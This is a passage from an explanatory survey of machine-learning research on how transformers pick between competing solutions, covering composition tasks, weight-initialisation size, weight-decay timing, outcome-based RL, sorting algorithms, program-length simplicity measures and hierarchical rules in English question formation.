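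Yildirim also tested composing permutations of five objects, where the order of the two inputs matters and known solutions don't rely on simple circles. Standard transformers generalised in 8 of 10 runs. Models with fixed-length vectors fitted the training set in every run but never generalised within 100,000 passes. Fixed attention weights didn't meaningfully speed up the standard models on this task either.

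## Learning how functions compose, or memorising the pairs

Composing permutations is one case of the wider problem of applying one operation and then another. A model can fit the training data either by learning each operation separately or by storing an answer for each combination, but only the first solution can handle combinations the model never saw.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, built a task that distinguishes learning how functions compose from memorising the pairs. Each input is a sequence of nine tokens containing two adjacent markers, which stand for operations on the number just before them. The other numbers are distractors. Marker 1 adds 5, marker 2 adds 1, marker 3 subtracts 2 and marker 4 subtracts 8. If 23 comes just before the markers "1 2", the answer is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29.

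Four markers give 16 ordered pairs. The researchers trained the model on 14 of them with correct answers. They deliberately trained it on "3 4" with a wrong answer, subtracting 6 instead of 10, and held out "4 3".

Suppose the number before "4 3" is 50. A model that composes the two operations outputs 50 − 8 − 2 = 40, while one that treats "4 3" as the same pair as "3 4" outputs 50 − 6 = 44. Zhang and colleagues call the first solution inferential, or reasoning-based, and the second symmetric, or memory-based.

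The training data support both answers. Additions and subtractions give the same result in either order, so swapping the markers never changes the answer in the 14 correct pairs. The symmetric solution extends this pattern to "4 3", while the rule-based solution has to treat "3 4" as an exception. Zhang and colleagues accept that "4 3" has no natural target in this design. A follow-up, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), held out the pair in both orders and included no wrong answers in training, so that only subtracting 10 fits the individual operations.

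### The size of the initial weights

Zhang and colleagues found that the size of the random starting weights largely determines which solution a transformer learns. They draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

1/d^γ

where d is the number of inputs to the layer and γ is the initialisation rate. A larger γ means smaller weights. For d = 400, the standard deviation is 0.05 at γ = 0.5, a common default, and about 0.008 at γ = 0.8. If a unit sums 400 independent inputs of typical size 1, its output has a typical size of 1 in the first case and 0.17 in the second.

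In models with one attention head per layer, the outcome depended on both γ and depth:

| Initial weights | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Small (large γ) | The rule-based answer to "4 3" |
| Larger | The symmetric answer, with nearly 100% accuracy in much of this range |
| Very large, in deeper models | Less than 90% accuracy even on the trained pairs |

A two-layer model learned the symmetric solution at γ = 0.5 and the rule-based one at γ = 0.8. Models with the GPT-2 architecture showed a similar trend.

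For each combination of γ and depth, the researchers tried nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers separately, then averaged over three seeds. The results therefore show the accuracy each combination can reach at a favourable learning rate, which may differ from what it usually reaches. In a three-layer model with γ = 0.5, raising the learning rate or weight decay within a certain range made the rule-based solution more likely.

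The follow-up found three phases in GPT-2 as the initial weights got smaller. With the largest weights, models failed on new inputs of every kind. With smaller weights, they generalised only to new numbers with familiar pairs, and with the smallest, they also handled the held-out pairs. In part of the middle phase, a model usually gave the same wrong answer to both orders of the held-out pair, although it had seen neither. It had apparently learned that order doesn't matter without learning what each marker does.

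### Why small weights might favour the rule

The proposed explanation starts by counting what each solution has to store. The rule-based solution needs four operations, plus the exception for "3 4" in the first experiment. The symmetric solution needs ten mappings, four for markers paired with themselves and six for pairs of different markers. Memorising every combination of number and markers requires storing far more.

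If a network starts with small weights, they have to grow before the network can fit the training data. Zhang and colleagues observed that the largest component of the embeddings grew first, followed by others until the model fitted the data. This resembles the gradual rank increase described earlier. If growth stops as soon as the model fits the data, training should favour the solution that needs the fewest components.

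The units' weights in the small-weight models also ended up aligned in a few shared directions, a pattern called condensation. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) derives a similar process for simplified transformers, in which the weights first condense and later collapse to low rank. With large initial weights, as in Lyu and colleagues' account of grokking, small relative changes are enough to fit the training data. The network can then fit each pair separately, so fitting the data depends less on finding what the pairs share.

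The two solutions also use attention differently. In the symmetric two-layer model, the first layer combines the two markers and the second adds the number. In the rule-based model, the first layer sends the number to each marker separately, and the second combines the results. The rule-based model also gives inputs with the same answer nearly parallel vectors, so the last feed-forward network can treat them alike. For example, 36 followed by "3 3" and 30 followed by "2 2" both give 32. In the symmetric model, the vectors for such inputs differ, and the last network has to learn the answer for each input.

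Smaller initial weights lead to both condensation and the rule-based solution, but the experiments don't establish that condensation causes the model to learn the rule. The 2024 paper contains no theorem.

### Tests on language data

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models on SCAN, where the task is to translate commands into actions, and COGS, where it is to translate sentences into formal representations of their meaning. Models with smaller initial weights and stronger weight decay handled new combinations better. With 20,000 training examples from COGS, models trained with either setting exceeded 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of combination, but their accuracy on new kinds still differed clearly. The researchers changed initialisation and weight decay together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

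They then trained GPT-2 Medium on 40 billion tokens of real text, starting from initial weights of different sizes. Models with smaller initial weights predicted the next token better. This advantage appeared after about 2 billion tokens when the text was all code, but only after about 30 billion when it was code mixed with Wikipedia. The researchers read this as a sign that smaller initial weights favour reasoning over memorising, though code and encyclopaedia text differ in many other ways.

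In the largest test, *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 0.9 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and models of 2.4 billion parameters on a trillion. The last column of the table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

| Parameters | γ | Weight decay | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 0.5 | 0.1 | 21.8% |
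| 0.9 billion | 1 | 1 | 40.2% |
| 2.4 billion | 0.5 | 0.1 | 52.8% |
| 2.4 billion | 0.58 | 1 | 63.8% |

Across 15 benchmarks, the average gain was about 4.6 percentage points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one. The larger model's score fell slightly on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro.

The result for the larger model is weak evidence about the effect of initialisation. Hang and colleagues kept γ close to the default in that model because small initial weights caused sudden jumps in the loss. In a layer with 2,000 inputs, changing γ from 0.5 to 0.58 makes the initial weights about 54% as large, whereas the weight decay was ten times as strong. In separate tests with 180 million parameters, strong weight decay brought models with different initial weights to similarly small final norms. Most of the gain in the larger model may therefore come from weight decay, which is an explicit regulariser.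 We also can't tell from higher benchmark scores whether a model composes operations as the synthetic task requires.

### When weight decay has to act

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, asks whether weight decay has to act throughout training or only during part of it. The task has eight markers, each standing for a random rearrangement of 16 items. Order now matters, so giving a pair the same answer as its reverse generally fails. Ali trained small two-layer transformers on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs, tested them on the other 19, and switched weight decay on for 5,000 of 20,000 steps.

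| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 0 to 5,000 | 15% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 74% |
| All 20,000, at a quarter of the strength | 91% |

Windows starting between steps 2,500 and 12,500 all gave 85% to 93%. Total weight decay (strength multiplied by duration) was the same in every row except the first, so timing mattered in these runs.

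Ali also reports a very sharp boundary early in training. Starting the window at step 100 instead of step 0 raised average accuracy from 15% to 61%, and starting at step 400 raised it to 93%. But the end of the window moved too. The windows from 0 to 5,000 and from 400 to 5,400 share 4,600 steps, so the difference could come from leaving out the first 400 steps or from adding the last 400. Moving the start while keeping the end fixed would separate these explanations.

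To explain the window, Ali analyses a simplified model without softmax or feed-forward layers. For an item with vector e and markers with vectors uᵢ and uⱼ, the output is

Mᵢⱼe + (uⱼᵀW₂uᵢ)·W₁e

The first term memorises the pairs, with a separate matrix Mᵢⱼ for each. The second is meant to represent the rule, with W₁ and W₂ shared by all pairs. Near the start of training, the memorising matrices learn at a rate that doesn't depend on the size of the initial weights. The shared term is a product of two trained matrices, so its rate is proportional to the square of that size. Halving the initial weights cuts its rate to a quarter.

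This leaves a period when the model has memorised the pairs but the shared matrices are still small. Weight decay during that period shrinks the memorised answers, which brings back errors that the shared matrices can learn to correct. If weight decay ends earlier, the model memorises the pairs afterwards. If it begins much later, the shared matrices receive almost no gradient, because the memorised answers already fit.

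| Claim | In the simplified model | In trained transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising is faster than learning the rule | Derived | Not measured directly |
| Weight decay has no effect if it comes too early | Derived for windows that end within roughly the first 500 steps | No effect from a window ending at step 5,000 |
| Weight decay in the middle leads to the rule | Derived | 85% to 93% accuracy |
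| Weight decay has no effect if it comes too late | Derived | Contradicted by the 74% in the last window |
| Smaller initial weights make success less reliable | Derived as a bound | 8 of 12 runs above 50% accuracy with the smallest weights, 12 of 12 with the largest |

The paper's list of contributions gives chance-level accuracy for the last window, which conflicts with its own results.

A more basic problem with the derivation is that the shared term can't represent the rule. For a given item, the vector W₁e is fixed and the markers change only the number that multiplies it, so the term can't point to the different items that different pairs require. The analysis is at best evidence that a product of two small matrices learns more slowly than a single matrix, so the case for a critical window depends on the experiments.

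Those experiments also complicate the advice to use small initial weights. Ali sets their size as a multiple of 1/√d, where a multiple of 1 corresponds to γ = 0.5 in the notation of Zhang and colleagues. Average accuracy over 12 runs was 97% at a multiple of 1.1 but 64% at 0.5 (γ of about 0.67). Without weight decay, accuracy stayed near 15% at every size tested. The number of training steps was fixed, so some models with small initial weights may have needed more training.

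Models also generalised best when their weights were moderately condensed a fifth of the way through training, and failed when the weights were much more or much less condensed. The most condensed models were trained with very strong weight decay, which may have harmed them in other ways.

The timing pattern held with SGD and, less reliably, with four layers. It didn't hold for modular addition, where constant weight decay produced grokking about five times sooner than a window did. On SCAN, no schedule produced a fully correct test answer. Most conditions had only three runs, and Ali didn't test the window in a large language model.

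### Rewards for the final answer only

In all these experiments, the training data include the correct output for each input. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model writes its own intermediate steps and receives a reward only if its final answer is right. Many different sequences of steps can therefore earn the same reward, and training makes the rewarded outputs more likely.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies this with two separate chains of n points. The prompt lists the links of both chains in arbitrary order and then names a starting point. The model outputs one point at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward of 1 if that chain contains the starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth can't reliably give the answer in a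 single step once the chains are long enough.

An efficient model follows the links forward to the end. An inefficient one may step mostly backward, occasionally forward, and almost never to another chain. It can take arbitrarily long, but it eventually reaches the correct end. Both can receive a reward arbitrarily close to 1, and the reward does not penalise length.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that gradient flow leads to the efficient method if a fixed share of the training examples start within a constant number of steps of the end. The time needed grows no faster than n². The trained model then steps forward with high probability from any point, including starting points farther from the end than any in training.

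The easy examples matter because an untrained model can learn little from a long chain. Suppose the model steps forward 80% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random point, after which it is equally likely to reach either end. The last column shows how much its chance of success improves if the jump rate falls from 20% to 19%.

| Steps to the end | Chance of no jump | Chance of a correct answer | Improvement in percentage points |
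|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 33% | 66% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 50.6% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 50.0007% | 0.0006 |

At 50 steps, jumping slightly less often hardly changes the reward, so the gradient is close to zero. Short chains give a useful gradient, and what the model learns from them also applies to long chains because the same weights control the step from every point. If every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain from the end, the model provably stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

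The same calculation shows why training favours short routes even when the reward doesn't depend on length. As long as the model sometimes jumps, a longer route gives it more chances to land on the wrong chain. The efficient method therefore earns more reward during training, although both methods can earn nearly full reward at the end.

The theorem assumes that the model already steps forward more often than backward, and sometimes switches chains, when training begins. It describes how training strengthens this existing preference, but doesn't establish that a model without it would find the efficient method. The model has one layer of linear attention, and only its attention matrix is trained. The proof also requires all the harder examples to start beyond a certain distance from the end, although experiments succeeded without this condition and with the value matrix trained too.

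Ran-Milo and colleagues tested how easy training examples affect the ability of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an existing 3-billion-parameter language model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations in which some variables depend on others. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on an even mixture of difficulties 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and a mixture of 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the same pattern. Easy examples also helped when the researchers fixed the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Training only on very easy problems failed.

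The evidence that these models prefer efficient methods is weaker. In a version of the task with a single chain of variables, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back from the target and then computed the values forward, according to a language model's annotations. But Qwen had already been trained on large amounts of human text, including worked solutions, and may have favoured this method before the reinforcement learning began.

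## Two sorting algorithms with the same training accuracy

Transformers can learn two methods of sorting that are equally accurate on lists of the length used in training. Only one also works on longer lists, which is called length generalisation. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found both methods in small models that were identical except for their random initial weights.

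Each input is a list of distinct whole numbers, usually 16 of them drawn from 1 to 256, followed by a separator. The model then outputs the numbers one at a time from smallest to largest. After 37, for example, it has to output the smallest number in the list that is greater than 37. The model has two layers with one attention head each and no positional encoding, which usually gives a transformer the position of each token. Gatmiry and colleagues trained it with AdamW on new random lists at every step, and every run used the same lists in the same order.

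This task needs only one attention layer, but the models have two. To find out which models used the second, Gatmiry and colleagues removed it from each trained model and kept the feed-forward network that follows it. The models they call single-stage still sorted every list, while those they call two-stage sorted almost none. With both attention layers in place, only the two-stage models sorted much longer lists almost perfectly.

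### Why longer lists are harder

In a single-stage model, the attention head usually gives most weight to the correct next number but also attends to several larger ones. On average, 3.6 numbers receive more than 4% of the attention. The rest of the network seems to select among these candidates, and its output can be correct even when the head gives most weight to the wrong number.

Choosing becomes harder when the candidates are close together. If a list contains K numbers drawn from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in sorted order is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and the chance that the next number is exactly one higher is K/N. For N = 256, this gives:

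| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Chance of a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 12.5% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

Single-stage models fail to sort consecutive numbers even in lists of 16, such as 101 to 116 in random order, while two-stage models sort them correctly. Such lists almost never occur in training, so the failure has no visible effect on training accuracy.

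The two layers of a two-stage model partly specialise by gap size. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, most two-stage models still predicted the next number correctly at a gap of 1 but failed at larger gaps. The researchers also forced each attention layer in turn to attend to a different number. At gaps of 20 or more, redirecting the first layer's direct effect on the output hardly ever changed the prediction, while redirecting the second layer nearly always did.

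At intermediate gaps, the first layer also seems to limit which numbers the second layer attends to. If the current number is 250 and the first layer attends to 270, the second layer mostly attends to numbers between the two. When Gatmiry and colleagues moved the first layer's attention to higher numbers, the number the second layer attended to most also rose, levelling off at about 300. This pattern did not hold when the first layer attended to a number very close to the current one, as it usually does in the longest lists. Specialisation by gap size therefore better explains success at those lengths.

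Results from training on lists of different lengths support the emphasis on gaps. Every two-stage model trained on lists of 16 or more numbers generalised essentially perfectly, but none trained on shorter lists did. Single-stage models trained on lists of 64, where small gaps are common, could sort 64 consecutive numbers.

A single attention layer can also generalise if it has more than one head. With two heads per layer, all the single-stage models that Gatmiry and colleagues tested handled longer lists, as did models with only one layer. The failure therefore comes from the solution that a single head learns from short lists, not from a general limit on one-layer sorting.

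### Choosing the solution through the initial weights

The relative size of the two layers' initial weights can determine which solution a model learns. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this with numbers from 1 to 128 and 100 random seeds per setting.

| Standard deviation, layer 1 | Standard deviation, layer 2 | Two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0% |

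They suggest that the layer with larger weights receives larger gradients and develops first. If the first layer solves the task early, little error remains to train the second. Models steered towards the two-stage solution could usually still sort longer lists, but a few generalised less well when the second layer's initial weights were too large.

In the composition tasks, the overall size of the initial weights determined whether a model learned the rule. Its effect on sorting is less regular. Training reached each solution about half the time when the weights in both layers started very small, and produced almost only single-stage models when they started very large. The results for sizes in between followed no simple trend.

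The two-stage solution also became more common when the task was harder for the model's size. Nearly all models were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, while most were two-stage when they went up to 512. With numbers up to 256, all models with 32-dimensional embeddings were two-stage, and none with 80-dimensional embeddings were.

### Finding a minimum and counting out coins

Using the second layer doesn't always help. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Both solutions appeared again, but now the single-stage models generalised better to longer lists.

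The two-stage models made more errors when many numbers were close to the minimum. This is common in longer lists, because the average gap between values falls from about 240 with 16 numbers to about 16 with 256. Single-stage models made fewer errors on such lists but more on some lists with repeated numbers, possibly because repeats compete for attention. If the second-smallest number appears 20 times, the minimum's attention score must exceed each copy's by more than ln 20, or about 3, to receive more attention than all the copies together. The researchers suggest that the second layer helps with repeats, but they studied this mechanism in less detail than the one for sorting.

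In a third task, the model receives a set of coin values and a target, and repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5, 12 and 20 and a target of 37, the remainders are 17, 5 and 0. As in sorting, models that relied more on the second layer tended to generalise better to larger sets of coins, but the relationship was weaker and many models fell between the two types.

### The shortest program

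These results bear on a proposal that transformers learn the simplest program that fits their training data. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) measure simplicity with RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. RASP-L excludes operations they expect to be hard to learn, such as arithmetic on positions. Each line of a RASP-L program takes at most one transformer layer.

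Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under two main conditions: a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that would fail on other inputs. They also offer a stronger "toy model", in which transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the training data. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) says they showed this, but they present it only as a possible mechanism and leave it to future work.

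The experiments fitted the conjecture. Transformers generalised on four tasks with short programs, including sorting, whose program is one line long, but not on three tasks without short programs, including parity. When the researchers let the model write down the running parity, which makes a short program possible, all models trained on up to 40 bits solved 50-bit inputs.

Another experiment compared program length with polynomial degree, a measure of simplicity based on how many bits interact. The label was 1 only if all 20 input bits were 1, but the last five bits were always 1 in training. A theory based on polynomial degree predicts that the model will ignore those five bits. The transformer instead used them correctly on every test input, as a one-line program that searches for a zero would. A bias toward low sensitivity also predicts this result, because the function that checks all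 20 bits outputs 1 for only one string and so has the lowest average sensitivity of all the functions that fit the training strings.

The sorting results are harder to reconcile with the toy model. The one-line program sorts lists of any length, but single-stage models fail on consecutive numbers, so they haven't learned that program exactly. A rule that always selects the shortest program also can't explain why the outcome changes with the random seed. The broader conjecture is less affected because it requires varied training data, and Gatmiry and colleagues used a single length in each run. Zhou and colleagues trained on lists of many lengths, and in their counting task found no generalisation when all training sequences had the same length.

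### Fewer layers or fewer rules

Program length also depends on what you count. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a language similar to RASP that allows loops, and a compiler that turns its programs into transformer weights. It represents each feed-forward network as a set of if-then rules, which gives another way to measure a program's size.

Parity can be computed by a sequential program or a counting program. The sequential program moves along the string one bit per layer and flips its answer at each 1. The counting program counts the 1s in a single layer, then looks up whether the total is even. Reduced to what strings of up to 20 bits require, the sequential program has 7 rules and the counting program has 31. The sequential program works at any length if the model has enough layers, while the counting program fails on any total that did not occur in training.

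Transformers trained on strings of up to 20 bits behaved like the counting program, which has fewer layers than the other program but more than four times as many rules. They had some success on longer strings with at most 20 ones but failed when there were more. For SCAN, the command-translation task, Shaw and colleagues wrote a sequential program that generalises but needs up to 512 layers. Trained transformers with as many as 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers still generalised poorly.

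These experiments compare outputs, so they don't prove that the models counted internally. They also don't show that training always minimises depth. In the sorting experiments, many models used an unnecessary second attention layer. In a test with four layers and equal initial weights, none of the 50 models worked with the first attention layer alone. With smaller initial weights in the later layers, 14 models did.

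In a later paper from the same group, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) test a broader measure of simplicity by adding a penalty for the number of bits needed to describe the weights. They compare models trained from random weights with one that started from weights compiled from a parity program.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy outside the training range |
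|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 56.4% |
| Random | Loss plus description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | Loss plus description length | 870 | 100% |

All three models fitted the training set perfectly, so a much simpler solution existed. The new objective favoured it, but training from random weights didn't reach it. This is only one task, and a better optimiser might find the simple solution. The result still shows that a short description alone doesn't make a solution easy for gradient descent to find.

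### Which measures of simplicity survive

Program-based measures better predict which tasks transformers can generalise on. Recent work mostly uses C-RASP, a more formal language whose programs count symbols and compare the totals. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports that transformers kept high accuracy across random seeds on strings longer than those in training if C-RASP could express the language, but lost accuracy as strings got longer if it could not.

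However, the existence of a C-RASP program is not enough to predict whether a transformer will generalise. C-RASP can't express parity in general, but it can if the number of a's has a fixed limit, and transformers still fail to generalise when that limit is moderately large. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by the size of the program. Checking for more than 50 a's takes one comparison, while checking for an even number up to 100 takes a list of 51 cases, much like the lookup table in the counting program for parity. For two restricted versions of C-RASP, they prove that a number of training examples exponential in the program's size is enough. If the first task checks for more than k a's and the second allows up to k pairs of a's, this bound is polynomial in k for the first and exponential in k for the second.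 In their experiments, transformers generalised almost perfectly on the first task and failed on the second.

The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but the parity task may need fewer. It also assumes a learner that can check every program up to a given size. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) similarly notes that earlier C-RASP guarantees rest on an idealised model of learning. For the full C-RASP language, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute how long the training strings must be.

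Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) found in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* that the depth of a C-RASP program predicts how many layers a transformer needs to generalise on a family of tasks with sequential dependencies. The sorting models show that training can use more layers than the minimum, and that the extra layer can help or hurt.

There is also some evidence that trained transformers contain simple programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) often recovered short RASP programs from small transformers that generalised to longer inputs. This suggests that program size can describe what a trained transformer computes as well as which tasks are easy, but it doesn't establish that training selects the shortest program available.

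Neither the number of rules nor the number of layers reliably predicts which of several solutions to the same task training will reach. A measure based on the size of the weights may do better. Zhou and colleagues propose one that uses the smallest weights able to implement a function robustly, and Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that wider models favour the single-stage solution because they can tell numbers apart with smaller weights. Even if such a measure worked, it might not predict which solution generalises. In the sorting and minimum tasks, generalisation depended on whether the inputs a solution got wrong became more common as the lists grew.

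## Forming questions by word order or by sentence structure

English yes/no questions are another case where two rules fit the same training data but disagree on new inputs. To turn "My walrus does move" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary (the helping verb "does") to the front and asks "Does my walrus move?" When a statement has two auxiliaries, the speaker has to choose which one to move.

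| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

The main auxiliary is the one that goes with the main verb, here "move". In the first statement it is also the first auxiliary, so both rules give the same question. In the second statement, the clause "who doesn't sing" puts another auxiliary before it, so only moving the main auxiliary gives a grammatical question. Researchers call "move the first auxiliary" the linear rule because it depends only on word order, and "move the main auxiliary" the hierarchical rule because it depends on how words group into phrases.

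Crain and Nakayama found in 1987 that children aged three to five mostly follow the hierarchical rule, although they rarely hear questions that rule out the linear one. Linguists still debate whether this requires an inborn bias towards hierarchical structure. Neural networks let researchers test which rule a learner without such a built-in bias acquires from similar evidence.

Most of these tests use an artificial dataset from McCoy, Frank and Linzen. In half of its 100,000 training examples, the model has to turn a statement into a question, and both rules fit all of these examples. In the other half, the model only has to copy a statement, and these statements include ones like the one about the walrus who doesn't sing. The test questions all come from statements for which the two rules produce different questions. Researchers usually score only the first word of the model's question,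 so a model that follows the linear rule gets 0%, one that follows the hierarchical rule gets 100%, and one that guesses among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't" gets 25%.

### Conflicting results

In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained three-layer transformers on the sequence-to-sequence objective, in which one part of the network reads the statement and another learns to produce the output sentence. They used SGD with early stopping, which ends training once accuracy stops improving on held-out examples like those in the training set. Over ten random seeds, the median score on the test questions was 0.03%, so the transformers almost always followed the linear rule. One type of recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, had a median of 32.9%.

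Artificial sentences may lack clues that real speech contains. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next word in 9.6 million words of speech from adults to children. They compared the probabilities the models gave to six versions of each question. Each version put one of the sentence's two auxiliaries at the front and deleted the first auxiliary, the main auxiliary or neither from the rest of the sentence. For example, the correct question for "The dog who has seen a boy did try" is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?"

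The transformers most often favoured the pattern "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which puts the first auxiliary at the front but deletes the main one. They chose one of the two versions that depend on hierarchy alone 27% of the time, while picking at random would give 33%. The models had learned other things about the speech, since they predicted it better than a standard model based on runs of five words. When Yedetore and colleagues trained transformers on about 11,000 pairs of statements and questions from the same source, the results again fitted the linear rule better than the hierarchical one.

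In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) returned to the artificial data and trained models for much longer, using 300,000 steps of predicting every token of the statement and the question. The average score on the test questions was still below 40% when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off, but it was between 80% and 90% by the end of training. The delay resembles grokking in modular addition, except that these models could already handle new sentences of the familiar kinds.

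Depth also mattered, as most runs succeeded at intermediate depths, while models with very few layers or as many as ten rarely or never did. Murty and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and used models of the wrong depth. But their experiment differed from Petty and Frank's in the optimiser and training objective too, so the results don't show which change mattered.

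### The effect of the training objective

To isolate the effect of the training objective, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the same artificial data with five objectives, using five seeds and 300,000 training steps for each (*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*). They also varied the depth, width and number of attention heads for the four objectives other than language modelling.

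| Objective | What the model learns to predict | Score on English questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | Every token of the statement and the output | 76% on average, with some runs at 100% |
| Prefix language modelling | Every token of the output | At best 60% on average, with 3 of 5 runs at 100% |
| Sequence-to-sequence | Every token of the output, with a separate network to read the statement | No run at 100% |
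| Classification | The auxiliary that begins the question | No run at 100% |
| Cloze completion | Auxiliaries hidden from the question | No run at 100% |

Long training alone doesn't produce the hierarchical rule. The effect of the objective isn't specific to transformers. A recurrent network also learned the hierarchical rule with language modelling but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective. Language modelling scored close to 100% on German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones, though prefix language modelling could match it on these tasks at some model sizes.

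Ahuja and colleagues suggest that hierarchical structure helps a model predict whole sentences. In the statement "My walrus that the dogs do like does move", a language model predicting the second auxiliary has to make it agree with "walrus", although "dogs" is closer. A sequence-to-sequence model receives the whole statement before it produces any output, so it can copy the auxiliary without identifying which noun it belongs to. When the researchers removed the copying examples, the language models' score on English questions fell sharply, which fits this explanation.

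A model can also score well by following a different rule. In another task, models change a sentence from past to present tense and must choose between forms such as "swims" and "swim". Sequence-to-sequence models did nearly as well as language models, but the first noun in this dataset is always the subject, so a model can choose the correct form by making the verb agree with the first noun. Simple classifiers could recover each word's grammatical category from the language model's internal vectors with 99% accuracy, compared with 50% for the sequence-to-sequence model.

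### Both rules inside one network

Language models follow the linear rule before they follow the hierarchical one. Ahuja and colleagues investigated whether the second rule replaces the first by switching off some attention heads and leaving all other weights unchanged. One model scored 30% on the test questions after 15,000 training steps. When the researchers used 100 test examples to choose which heads to keep, the pruned model scored 100%. When they chose heads to produce the opposite behaviour, it scored 0% but still answered the familiar questions perfectly.

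The same pruning procedure found neither rule in networks with random weights, so pruning alone didn't create the two subnetworks. Both remained throughout most of training, even as the full model's score rose. After 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule were added, pruning no longer found a linear subnetwork. But competition between groups of heads can't explain every case, because models with one head per layer averaged about 70% on the test questions even though pruning recovered neither rule in them.

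### Comparing two grammars

Ahuja and colleagues argue that a simplicity bias could explain why transformers learn the hierarchical rule. This rule looks more complicated than the linear one, but they argue that the comparison changes when a rule has to account for whole sentences. To test this, they write a grammar for each rule and calculate which is more probable given the training data.

They use verb agreement in single sentences, such as "my zebra by the yaks swims", because grammars for pairs of statements and questions would be harder to write. Under the linear rule, the verb agrees with the most recent noun, "yaks", which gives "swim".

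1. The hierarchical grammar is context-free, which means that it builds sentences from phrases inside other phrases. The linear grammar is regular, which means that it produces a sentence from left to right, one word at a time. Each can generate 180 sentence types, where a type is a sequence of categories such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The training data consist of the 120 types that both can generate.
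2. Each grammar gets a prior probability that falls with every extra symbol and rule. A context-free grammar can define a noun phrase once and reuse it in several places, so it needs only 38 rules, compared with 63 for the regular grammar.
3. The likelihood is the probability that the grammar would generate the training types, once the probabilities of its rules have been fitted to them.
4. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives the posterior probability, up to a factor that is the same for every grammar. With logarithms, this becomes a sum.

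The comparison includes two extreme grammars, one that only lists the training types and one that lets any category follow any other. Values closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Log prior | Log likelihood | Log posterior | Log posterior with only 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
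| Any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

The list fits best. It gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120, for a log-likelihood of 120 × ln(1/120), or about −574. But its prior is very low because it specifies every type separately. The hierarchical grammar's log-likelihood is 23 lower than the linear grammar's, but its log prior is 252 higher, so its log posterior is 229 higher. With only 12 types, the data are too limited to justify either rule, and the grammar that allows any order has the highest posterior.

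Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences from each dataset behaved accordingly. They chose the main verb form that fits the hierarchical rule almost every time when the dataset had 120 types, and about half the time when it had 12.

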